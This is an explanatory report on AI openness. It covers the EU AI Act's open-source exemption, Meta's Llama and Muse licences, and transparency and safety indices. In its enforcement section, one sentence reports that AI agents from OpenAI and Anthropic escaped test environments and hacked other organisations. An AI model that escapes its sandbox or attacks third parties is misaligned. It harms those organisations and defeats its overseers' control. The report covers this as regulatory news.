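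Personal data can also count as payment. A developer that requires an email address for a download and then uses it for marketing would lose the exemption. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 103*, developers may use personal data to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, but the Commission's guidelines allow this only for security. A developer that collected data to fix compatibility problems could cite the recital against the Commission.

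The developer must publish the weights, information on the architecture and information on usage. Usage information includes at least the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and whatever others need to build it into a product. The developer does not have to publish training data, training code or test results. The Act's test is therefore closest to the G7's Open Weights AI label and much less demanding than the OSAID. A release can qualify for the legal benefits of open source and still be open-washing by the OSI's standard.

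### Two models under the test

Mistral-7B is far too small to reach the systemic-risk threshold, and its weights are under Apache 2.0, which grants all four rights. Mistral also sells access to models, but anyone can download this one for free, so the paid service is optional. The weights are public, and Mistral has described the architecture at least in part. Usage information is in doubt because in 2024 the Radboud team gave the chatbot version no points for its model card. Mistral can skip both sets of documentation as long as it has described the model's capabilities and limitations somewhere else. It never needed a representative because it is a French company.

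Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 model does not qualify for the open-source exemption, whatever else Alibaba publishes, because its licence allows only non-commercial use. Alibaba must therefore write both sets of documents for this model and have a representative in the EU. The larger Qwen2.5 models under Apache 2.0 can qualify. A limit on user numbers, such as the one in Meta's Llama licences, also rules out the exemption. Neither company has to comply immediately, because developers have until 2 August 2027 for models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

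### Whether the exemption rewards secrecy

Once a developer has met these conditions, it gains nothing more under the Act by disclosing more. Suppose one company posts its weights under Apache 2.0 with a page of usage notes, while a start-up publishes its weights, training code, full dataset and test results but forbids commercial use. Only the start-up has to write the documentation on training and testing and keep it up to date, even though outsiders already know far more about its model than about the company's. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse saw this danger in judging openness by the licence alone.

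The public loses less than this comparison suggests, because the file for regulators is confidential and outsiders would not see it even if the company had to write one. Regulators and the businesses that build on the model lose more, because the company does not have to tell them how it trained or tested the model.

Public weights do allow some scrutiny, as supporters of the exemption can argue. A business can test the model on the tasks it cares about, and the AI Office can run its own evaluation without asking for access. Such tests may be more informative than results the developer selected. Recital 102, which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines, presumes "high levels of transparency and openness" when the weights, architecture and usage information are public. But the weights do not show what the developer tested before release, or which problems it found and left unfixed.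 The Act's reason for still requiring a training summary applies equally to safety testing, yet exempt developers do not have to document their testing.

The exemption also helps small developers. A volunteer project may have nobody to maintain a technical file, and a representative in the EU could be a serious cost. However, the relief depends on the licence, not the developer's size, so Alibaba can claim it for a small model while a start-up that sells commercial licences cannot.

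Small developers have some protection even without the open-source exemption. Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes an existing model normally takes on these duties only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and then has to document only the changes. The duties also apply only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist may fall outside them. An exemption based on size would help small developers more directly. Recital 102 offers a better argument for the present rule, that open models contribute to research and economic growth, since people can benefit from reusing a model whoever made it. That argument supports light paperwork, but it does not justify excusing exempt developers from publishing even a short account of their testing.

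### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *European Legal Update* (2026), from the Baltic law firm Sorainen, reports that the Commission adopted detailed procedural rules on 20 July.

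The EU has also amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the wording of the open-source exemption in Article 53 is unchanged. 高 (2026) lists the main changes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The EU delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the people shown.

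Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Some concerned security, but according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It contacted developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. Open-source developers must still comply with the copyright rules and publish a training summary, so the exemption would not have shielded them from the copyright questions.

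The cases that have progressed furthest do not concern openness. In October the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January.

As of early December 2026, there was no known ruling or public complaint under the Act about a false open-source claim. A company that builds on a model could still complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A rival developer or a rater that does not build on the model cannot use this channel.

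Such a complaint would have to be about missing documents. Articles 53 and 54 deny a restricted model the open-source exemption, but they do not forbid its developer to call it "open source". A developer that misused the label but wrote all the documentation would not be breaking these rules. The Act therefore discourages false claims only when a developer relies on them to avoid a duty, and whether the label misleads customers falls under other laws.

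### Why a rater must know who was exempt

Two developers can both comply with the Act after doing very different amounts of work. A closed developer has to record its training process and test results, while an exempt developer does not have to record either. A safety rater might reasonably count compliance as evidence of good practice, but if it gives both developers the same credit, the exempt one may be getting points for documentation that does not exist. It would also be a mistake to treat an exempt developer's missing documentation as a breach of the law.

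Under the guidelines, developers assess for themselves whether they qualify. A rater therefore has to check the licence, any charges, the published information and whether the model has systemic risk. The release date matters too, because a developer with an older model may simply be using the extra time the Act allows.

The problem largely disappears for the most advanced models, because their developers owe the same duties whether or not they release the weights. For smaller models, a rater that wants to reward documentation should score the test results and training details that the developer has published, and record legal status separately.

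## Meta's Llama: a restricted release called open source

Llama is a family of language models that Meta has offered for download since 2023. Meta promoted it as open source, although its licence limits who may use the models and for what. The first Llama went only to researchers whose applications Meta had approved. Llama 2 was also available to businesses, and the dispute over calling the models open source began with its release.

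### What Meta released and withheld

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 and 3.1 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | July 2023 | April and July 2024 | April 2025 |
| Weights, inference code and model card | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research paper | Yes | Yes, with 3.1 | No |
| Original training code | No | No | No |
| Training datasets | No | No | No |
| Limit on large companies | 700 million monthly users | 700 million monthly users | 700 million monthly users |
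| Using outputs to improve other language models | Forbidden | Forbidden in 3, allowed from 3.1 | Allowed |
| Exclusion of EU developers | No | No | Yes, for multimodal models |

Meta described its training methods in long papers for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, but it announced Llama 4 with only a blog post and a model card. It said little about the training data for any of these models. The Llama 4 model card mentions public and licensed data, public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and people's interactions with Meta AI. Facebook users can learn from this that Meta may have trained on their public posts, but nobody outside the company can search the data for a particular post or work out how much came from each source.

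Meta also delayed releasing the weights of the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 because it had not had enough time to red-team the model. The delay made Llama 2 less open, but a safety rater would probably approve of the reason.

### The licence terms

Meta wrote its own licence for each generation of Llama. A company needs separate permission, which Meta may refuse, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model came out. The limit applies only to that month's count, so a start-up that later grows past it can keep using the version it has. The clause affects only a few of the world's largest technology companies, several of them Meta's direct competitors, but an open-source licence cannot exclude even one company.

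Users must also follow an acceptable-use policy that forbids, among other things, terrorism, child abuse material, malicious code, fraud, military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure. The licence refers to this policy, which is on a separate web page. In the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), Gabriel Toscano of Duke University warns that such linked policies can change over time. He was discussing the licences for DeepSeek and Grok, but the same applies to Llama.

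The Llama 4 licence adds a geographical limit. It withholds the rights to multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from people who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. An American company can license the models, and Europeans may use products built on them, so Toscano's summary of the limit as a ban on use within the EU is too broad. The licence still excluded developers based in the EU almost entirely, because both models Meta released, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal.

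### The argument over the word

Meta introduced Llama 2 as the next generation of its "open source large language model". Within days, Stefano Maffulli of the OSI welcomed the wider access but objected to the term. The OSI's definition of open source software forbids discrimination against people or groups, which rules out the user limit, and against fields of use, which rules out the acceptable-use policy.

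In an essay published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, compared Llama's prospects with those of Linux and argued that open-source AI would be safer because many people could examine it. Anyone may use Linux for any purpose and read its source code, but Llama users have neither freedom in full. The safety argument is partly right. Outsiders with the weights can test how a model behaves and look for flaws, but they cannot trace those flaws to training data that Meta has kept private.

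After the OSI published the OSAID that October, Meta said it disagreed with the definition. It argued that there was no single definition of open-source AI and that earlier ones did not cover the complexity of modern models. It also said its licence and acceptable-use policy helped keep people safe.

The complexity of AI models is a reasonable argument about training data, where the comparison with software fails. It is irrelevant to the user limit, which would also prevent ordinary software, such as a word processor, from qualifying as open source. Maffulli's objection dates from more than a year before the OSAID and does not depend on it. Meta's safety argument applies to the ban on harmful uses, but it does not clearly support the user limit, because a company with 700 million users is not obviously more likely to misuse a model than a small one.

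### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta has since changed its licences and, to some extent, its wording. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model in a new family, as a proprietary product. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had promised the family would include "new open source models".

Meta released Muse Glimmer, the first downloadable Muse model, on 10 August. It has 30 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a personal computer. Its licence, Apache 2.0, has no user limit or acceptable-use policy. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old". Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, reports a more exact judgement from Amanda Brock, the head of OpenUK. She said that Glimmer has a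 true open-source licence but is not fully open source, because Meta released the weights without the training data, code and other components.

On its developer site, Meta accurately calls Glimmer "an open-weight model". Other descriptions were looser. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, wrote that Meta was "open sourcing the model weights". The licence is open source, but the weights don't meet the OSAID's standard for open-source weights. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) both described the model as open source, while Dent (2026) put the term in quotation marks in *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*.

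Zuckerberg published another long essay the same day. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), he wrote that "American open source models" should be the best in the world. Meta thus used the precise term for its product and the broader one in its appeal to policymakers. In 2025, its announcement had likewise called Llama 4 "open-weight" while Zuckerberg presented it as a success for open-source AI. A legislator who has read only the essay may think that Meta publishes far more than it does.

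Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. It is much larger, with 816 billion parameters, and its licence is closer to Llama's. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the Muse Model License as having "limited commercial terms". *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. It also reports that products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label and that the licence prohibits military and critical-infrastructure uses.

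Meta published some supporting code for the model. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) lists software that speeds up inference and supports fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning. Developers can use this software to run and adapt the model, but it is not the code Meta used to train it. Meta does not describe Muse Spark Open as "open source" in the announcement, so the release is restricted but is not an example of open-washing.

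### Llama 4 in each scheme

The table applies the four schemes to Llama 4. The Radboud score is an estimate from the index's current criteria and may differ from the team's own marks.

| Scheme | Result | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| OSAID | Fail | Use restrictions, no training code, too little data information |
| MOF | No class | Weights without an open licence, no technical report |
| Radboud index | About 3 to 3.5 of 12 | Two points for weights, partial credit for architecture and the model card |
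| G7 label | Weights Available AI | Commercial, geographical and use-case limits |

None of the schemes supports the claim that Llama 4 is open source, but they differ in how much weight they give the restrictions. The licence alone makes Llama 4 fail the OSAID and excludes it from every MOF class. In the Radboud index, the licence lowers the score by at most one point, so Llama 4 scores close to Mistral Large 3, which has an Apache 2.0 licence. Under the G7's typology, the licence determines which of the two lower labels applies.

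If Meta moved Llama 4 to Apache 2.0 and released nothing else, its G7 label would rise to Open Weights AI and its Radboud score would rise by about half a point. Llama 4 would still fail the OSAID for lack of code and data information, and it would still have no MOF class without a technical report. Muse Glimmer, the nearest real example of such a change, qualifies as Open Weights AI but fails the OSAID. Its MOF class depends on whether Meta's documents describe the training data and test results well enough.

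### How the label distorts a rating

Raters can go wrong by treating a developer's description as evidence, and press coverage may seem to confirm that description. In April 2026, almost three years after the OSI objected, Ars Technica still referred to the "open source Llama model family". A rater who finds the same words in Meta's statements and in a respected publication might reasonably consider the question settled, although the journalist may simply have repeated the company's term.

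The "open source" label then affects how raters score items it does not describe. A rater who takes the term to mean what it means in software may assume that outsiders can inspect Llama's training code, or that Meta has at least documented its data properly. The public weights make this assumption look plausible, but a developer can release weights and still disclose less than before. Meta's score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on disclosure, fell while Meta was still promoting Llama as open source.

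In this illustrative calculation, a rater gives up to 20 points for each of five items and scores Llama 4 twice, once by checking each item and once by relying on Meta's "open source" label. The last column shows the score for an imaginary rival whose developer accurately calls it "open-weight" and releases the same components as Llama 4 under Apache 2.0.

| Item | Llama 4, checked | Llama 4, from the label | Rival, checked |
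|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Licence | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Training code | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Training data | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Documentation | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| **Total** | **30** | **80** | **50** |

The label adds 50 points to Llama 4's score, putting it 30 points ahead of its rival when it should be 20 points behind. The developer that described its model more accurately therefore ranks lower. If these items made up a fifth of an overall safety grade, the mistake would raise Meta's grade by 10 points out of 100 without any change in how Meta tested or protected the model.

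A false label can also put a model in the wrong comparison group. A researcher who wants to know whether open-source developers document their data better than closed ones might put Llama 4 in the same group as OLMo. Llama's missing data documentation would lower the group's average and make openness look less useful for scrutiny than it is. Among closed models, Llama would look better because its weights are available. It should be compared with other open-weight models under restricted licences.

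Raters can avoid most of these errors by checking the components and licence before they read the announcement, and by recording the developer's wording in a separate field. If a company keeps using a term after learning that its licence doesn't fit, that is evidence about how it communicates, and a transparency rating could count it once, under its own heading.

### How many models have custom licences, or none

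Llama's licence is part of a wider pattern. Toscano, mentored by the Open Source Initiative, examined about 20,000 models he found by searching Hugging Face for the word "open". Nearly 60% had no stated licence. About 23% used Apache 2.0, and about 5% used MIT, the next most common licence.

Custom licences were much rarer. Meta's licences for Llama 2 to Llama 3.2 covered 633 models, about 3% of the sample. Another 4% were labelled "other", which developers commonly use for licences that Hugging Face does not list, and just over half a percent had one of the OpenRAIL licences. Together these make up about 8%, but this figure is approximate because the label "other" gives so little information about the licence.

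The share without a licence is well above the 31% that Longpre and colleagues found among downloads of popular models, but Toscano counted every model equally, however obscure. His search also picked up models that merely had "open" somewhere in the name or description, so his figures do not measure how many models falsely claim to be open source.

Even a small share of custom licences can affect many users, because most models in the sample were adaptations of other developers' models. Toscano therefore looked separately at large developers. None of the 70 models he found on Meta's main Llama account had a standard open-source licence, compared with 33 of 39 from Mistral and 236 of 362 from Alibaba's Qwen team. He found that developers tended to use custom licences for their largest models and standard ones for smaller or older models. Meta did the same in 2026, releasing Glimmer under Apache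 2.0 and Muse Spark Open under its own licence.

Some developers who adapt a restricted model keep its licence label. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a version of Muse Spark Open converted for use on local machines, carries the Muse licence tag, so anyone who finds that copy can see that restrictions apply. But uploaders select the tag themselves. Toscano suggests that Hugging Face could require developers to choose a licence and check it when they upload a model.

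### Use restrictions as a safety measure

A ban on harmful uses makes a model less open under every scheme in the table above, yet a safety rater might give the developer credit for it. These judgements are consistent, because some of the freedoms that count towards openness can cause harm. Combining them in a single score creates a practical problem, because the same clause then both adds and subtracts points.

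The restrictions serve different purposes. Llama's user limit and the $20 million threshold for Muse Spark Open protect Meta's commercial position. The exclusion of EU developers appeared as the EU was introducing its AI rules, which suggests that it protects Meta from legal risk. Only the bans on particular uses have a plausible safety purpose. A rater who gave safety credit for "a restricted licence" would also be rewarding the commercial and legal restrictions.

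Even the bans are hard to enforce after people have downloaded the weights. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple desktop computers. Someone who runs it that way sends nothing to Meta or to a hosting company, so nobody else can see how they use it. Meta would have to learn of a breach from a public product, a published paper or a whistleblower. It would then have to identify the user and bring a claim in a country whose courts would enforce the licence. It is also unclear how far, if at all, copyright protects weights.

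One breach did become public in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and broke its policy. The policy gave Meta grounds to object, but Meta could not take back the weights the researchers already had. Days later Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US government agencies and contractors working on defence and national security, an exception to its own ban on military use.

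The commercial terms are probably easier to enforce than the safety terms. A hosting company with more than $20 million in revenue advertises its services, has assets and employs lawyers, so Meta can find it and sue it. The safety terms do less to restrain the people most likely to misuse a model, because a fraudster with a private copy has little to fear from a licence.

Bans can also hinder defenders. On a plain reading, the critical-infrastructure clause would stop a water company from using Muse Spark Open to find weaknesses in its own control systems, while an attacker would ignore the clause.

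Supporters of Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), the family that includes BLOOM's licence, have a reasonable answer to some of these objections. No licence stops a determined criminal, but many harmful uses involve ordinary companies that want to stay within the law. A firm considering a tool for automated decisions about people's legal rights may drop the idea if its lawyers find that the licence forbids it. The ban also gives hosting services and websites a clear reason to remove an abusive application. Anyone who shares the model or an adapted version must pass on the restrictions, so they should reach people who never dealt with the original developer.

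RAIL licences also avoid some of the faults of Llama's licence. BLOOM's licence lists the forbidden uses in its own text instead of on a web page that the developer can edit, and it has no clause aimed at large competitors. BLOOM's makers gave up the open-source label under the OSAID for a stated ethical purpose, which is easier to defend than Llama's user limit.

The main objection is that a model developer is poorly placed to decide what counts as harm for every user in every country. Terms such as "discriminating" or "false information" need interpretation, and a cautious user may avoid lawful research for fear of breaching them. Governments can ban the worst uses and enforce those bans through police and courts, whatever the licence allows. That weakens the case for repeating criminal law in a licence. RAIL terms do more where the law has gaps, as it does for some automated decisions.

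A safety rater could reasonably give a little credit for a specific ban if the developer also accepts reports of breaches and can show cases where it acted. A safeguard that works without the user's cooperation should get much more credit. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public, and reports that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's safety framework. Users can remove trained safeguards too, but that takes some effort and skill, unlike ignoring a licence.

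## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: released weights and disclosed facts

Meta gave the public Llama's weights but little information about how it made them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, on how much of that kind of information they disclose. It includes developers that don't release weights. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) hosts the index, and researchers there and at several other universities have published it since 2023. Readers can use the third edition, from December 2025, to check whether companies that release weights also disclose more.

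### How the team scores a company

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources that went into a model. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and the 36 "downstream" indicators cover its use, the company's policies and monitoring. The index assessed each company on its flagship model as of May 2025.

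The researchers asked 23 companies to write a report on their own practices, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the researchers compiled the report from the company's public documents. An AI agent built on Claude 4 helped with the search, and the researchers checked what it found. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

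The Foundation Model Transparency Index excludes universities and non-profits, and so omits OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI. Nvidia, Microsoft and Cohere declined to take part. The index counts a company as open if it released its flagship's weights, whatever the licence, so Meta's restricted Llama 4 is in the same group as DeepSeek-R1, which has an MIT licence. The comparison is therefore between open-weight and closed models, and does not cover the developers that release the most components.

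The index awards points for disclosure rather than good conduct, so a company can earn the point for its data workers' pay and protections by stating that it does not know about them. A company can also miss a point despite publishing relevant information. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta no point for energy use because Meta reported the power of its processors in watts instead of the total energy. But Meta also published the total hours they ran, 7.38 million, and multiplying the two gives roughly 5,200 megawatt-hours.

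### What released weights are worth

Releasing weights satisfies only one indicator by definition, which is whether the weights are open. Developers that release weights almost automatically satisfy two more, because people need the information to run the model. One covers the model's basic properties, such as size and architecture, and the other requires a detailed description of the architecture. The published scores imply that all five open-weight developers earned both points. Among the eight closed developers, only Writer, which sells AI to businesses, earned the point for basic properties, and none earned the point for a detailed description of the architecture.

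Another indicator is whether users can see the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer. Anyone who runs a reasoning model on their own computer can see this text, but the developer of a closed model can choose to show it too. Releasing weights is therefore worth three or four points out of 100.

Releasing a model's weights does not satisfy the indicators on data sources. For Llama 4, Meta earned points for naming its web crawler and the services whose data it used, but not for public datasets or licensed sources, which it did not name. It earned 4 of the 12 points for disclosing how it acquired data.

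DeepSeek earned only 2 of those 12, both for synthetic data (data generated by other models). It said that R1's base model was trained on web pages and e-books. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, this was not enough, because DeepSeek did not make clear whether it had crawled the pages itself or used existing datasets, or where all the data for the later stages came from. Someone with R1's weights could not work this out from them.

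Scores for computing power follow a similar pattern. Meta earned 2 of the 9 points, for naming its own cluster as the provider and for reporting carbon emissions. DeepSeek earned 4, the third-best result, for publishing facts about its hardware and training time, not for releasing its weights.

Releasing weights can make usage harder to report, since a developer cannot count what people do on their own machines. This only partly excuses missing data, because the Foundation Model Transparency Index gives credit to a company that explains which information it lacks and who holds it. IBM and Writer explained that they lacked usage data from the businesses deploying their models. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta earned none of the five points for usage data, while Anthropic, a closed developer, earned three.

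### The scores

| Company | Score | Weights of flagship | Main customers | Report written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Open | Businesses | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Closed | Businesses | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Open | Businesses | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Closed | Both | Index team |
| Google | 41 | Closed | Both | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Closed | Businesses | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Closed | Both | Company |
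| DeepSeek | 32 | Open | Both | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | Open | Consumers | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Open | Both | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | Closed | Both | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | Closed | Consumers | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | Closed | Both | Index team |

The exact mean is 40.69. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), correctly rounds it to 41, while the paper's abstract gives 40. The paper also gives two different scores each for Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31). The table uses the higher scores because they fit the exact mean.

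Mistral counts as closed because its flagship in May 2025, Medium 3, was available only through an API, although the company has released the weights of many other models. Moving Mistral to the open group would roughly halve the difference between the two groups' averages.

### How much of the gap rests on IBM

Wan and colleagues report that the open-weight developers outscored the closed ones overall and in all three domains. Averaging the published scores gives 50.0 for the five open-weight developers and 34.9 for the eight closed ones, a gap of 15.1 points. Without IBM, the open-weight average falls to 38.8 and the gap to 3.9, so IBM accounts for about three-quarters of the difference.

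Removing the best company from only one side is a little unfair. If Writer, the best closed developer, is also left out, the open-weight developers' mean score is 9.2 points higher. But the closed group has the higher median, 37 compared with 32. With so few companies, the size of the gap and even its direction depend on which average is used.

The topic scores show where the gap comes from. The next table adds up the scores for the topics the paper reports, which cover 89 of the 100 indicators.

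| Domain | Indicators covered | Open-weight average | Open-weight average without IBM | Closed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 26 of 34 | 11.4 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Model | 30 of 30 | 17.4 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| Downstream | 33 of 36 | 15.8 | 12.3 | 16.4 |

The open developers' upstream lead is the best evidence that openness and transparency go together, because it remains when IBM is excluded and concerns facts that the weights do not contain. AI21 Labs accounts for much of the remaining lead, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta still average 6 of the 26 available points, a small lead over the closed developers' 3.9.

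Excluding IBM and the three points that come with the weights shrinks the lead on model indicators from 5.9 points to less than half a point.

On the downstream topics in the table, the closed developers are slightly ahead even with IBM included. The open-weight developers' reported lead in the whole domain must therefore be very small and come from the three accountability indicators the table omits. Without IBM, the closed developers are about 4 points ahead. Companies that run a model as a service have more reason to write rules for its users and report how they enforce them.

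IBM earned every upstream point, including one for releasing code that others can use to train and run the model, so its lead does not come mainly from its weights. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team's own announcement of the results, IBM was also the only company that described its training data in enough detail for others to replicate it and let outsiders such as auditors see it. The test for whether others can replicate the data is based on the OSAID's two lists, one of public data and one of obtainable data.

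Some of IBM's score may also reflect how carefully it filled in the form. The index team supplied a sample answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers follow its format. Stanford's centre also has a partnership with IBM, though Wan and colleagues write that such ties did not affect the scores. RedMonk did not credit IBM with full training code in 2026, but it may have looked at a different model or applied a stricter test.

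### Business customers and self-written reports

The high scorers have more in common than open weights. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses and wrote their own reports. The next table compares open-weight and closed developers within each of these groups, with the number of companies in brackets.

| Group | Open-weight average | Closed average |
|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly to businesses | 80.5 (2) | 55.5 (2) |
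| Serves consumers, alone or alongside businesses | 29.7 (3) | 28.0 (6) |
| Wrote its own report | 64.0 (3) | 46.8 (4) |
| Index team wrote the report | 29.0 (2) | 23.0 (4) |

Among companies that serve consumers, the average score is almost the same whether or not they release weights. Scores differ much more by type of customer, averaging 68 for the four companies that sell mainly to businesses and 28.6 for the other nine. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on a model takes on some of its risks, so it asks harder questions about data and testing than an ordinary user. Their classification is crude, since it depends only on whether the company has a consumer app and an API. Amazon is also an exception, scoring 39 despite its business customers.

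Companies that wrote their own reports average 54.1, and those whose reports the team wrote average 25.0. The gap exists partly because a company can use its report to publish facts that no outsider could have found, such as an organisation chart. For 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. These disclosures still make the companies more transparent, because the team publishes the reports. But the score also depends partly on whether a company had staff with time to answer 100 questions. One company declined to take part because its team was too busy.

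The companies that wrote reports may also have been more open about their practices to begin with. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on things a company must already have made public, such as terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. The gap in total scores is much larger, which suggests that much of it came from the reports themselves.

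DeepSeek and Alibaba might have scored higher if they had written reports, but Meta scored only 31 with one and Anthropic scored 46 without one.

All four companies that sell mainly to businesses also wrote their own reports, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Among the seven companies that wrote reports, those four average 68, while the other three, Google, Meta and OpenAI, average 35.7. Writing a report is therefore not enough to explain the high scores. Selling mainly to businesses is the better explanation, but four companies are too few to establish it.

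### Meta's and Mistral's falling scores

Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, and Mistral's from 55 to 18. These falls reflect changes to the test as well as any change in the companies' conduct. The team wrote 55 of the 100 indicators from scratch, left only 9 unchanged, and modified, merged or split the rest. Some of these became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of several abilities, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

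The harder test does not fully explain the fall in scores, since IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72 on the same new indicators. Wan and colleagues also found that Meta had stopped disclosing some facts. In 2024 Meta reported using 16,000 processors, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of processor and the total running time. It also stopped describing the stages of training and the behaviour it had tried to prevent. Meta disclosed less about these subjects even though its weights were available for download in both years.

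Mistral's 37-point fall is harder to interpret. In 2024 the team scored Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, using a report that Mistral had written. In 2025 it scored a closed model using a report that the team had compiled. The fall could reflect the change of model, the lack of a report from Mistral, the new indicators or greater secrecy at the company. The loss of the weights cannot directly explain much of the fall. Mistral lost 15 of the points on upstream indicators, where it scored zero in 2025.

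### "Open" as a stand-in for "transparent"

Whether a company released its flagship model's weights barely predicts whether it scored above the mean. Guessing "above" for the open-weight developers and "below" for the closed ones is right for 7 of the 13 companies, about as good as tossing a coin. It wrongly places DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba above the mean, and Writer, Anthropic and Google below it. Guessing from whether a company sells mainly to businesses is right for 10.

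Stanford HAI similarly warns against assuming that a company that releases weights will also be transparent about its practices. A rater who assumes this would overrate Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which Wan and colleagues consider arguably the most prominent open developers of 2025. These three are less transparent than the other open developers in the group, so a rater who knows "open" models mainly through Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek has not seen the more transparent ones.

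The index does not show that openness is useless as evidence. Anyone can verify a model's size and architecture from its weights, whereas readers have to trust a closed developer's description. The index also covers only companies. Developers such as the Allen Institute release much more than weights, so they would probably do well on the upstream indicators, and including them would strengthen the link between openness and transparency.

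No 2026 edition of the index was known as of early December 2026, although Wan and colleagues published the 2025 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that year. The scores therefore describe models that are well over a year old, and a rater should not apply Llama 4's score to Muse Spark Open. Wan and colleagues had matched their data indicators to the EU's template and expected the EU AI Act's training summaries to raise scores in the next edition.

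More recent evidence is narrower but supports the same conclusion. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none included the account of the training data that the OSI's definition requires.

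## The FLI AI Safety Index: how released weights affect a safety grade

While the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what companies disclose, the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades how responsibly they develop and deploy AI. One of its indicators counts against companies that publish the weights of their best models. FLI is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Mistral came last in the index's fourth edition, published in July 2026, and objected that the approach penalised open-source efforts.

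### How the reviewers graded nine companies

FLI's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from model cards, research papers, benchmark results and press reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains:

- *Risk Assessment* (6 indicators): tests for dangerous abilities, and outside checks on those tests.
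- *Current Harms* (9): safety benchmarks, safeguards, privacy, incidents and military use.
- *Safety Frameworks* (4): the company's written rules for managing severe risks.
- *Existential Safety* (4): plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- *Governance and Accountability* (4): legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- *Information Sharing* (10): disclosure, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation.

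Seven outside experts in AI and its governance, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best. The indicators in a domain have no fixed weights, so one reviewer could base a Current Harms grade mainly on benchmarks and another mainly on lawsuits. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, so each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has.

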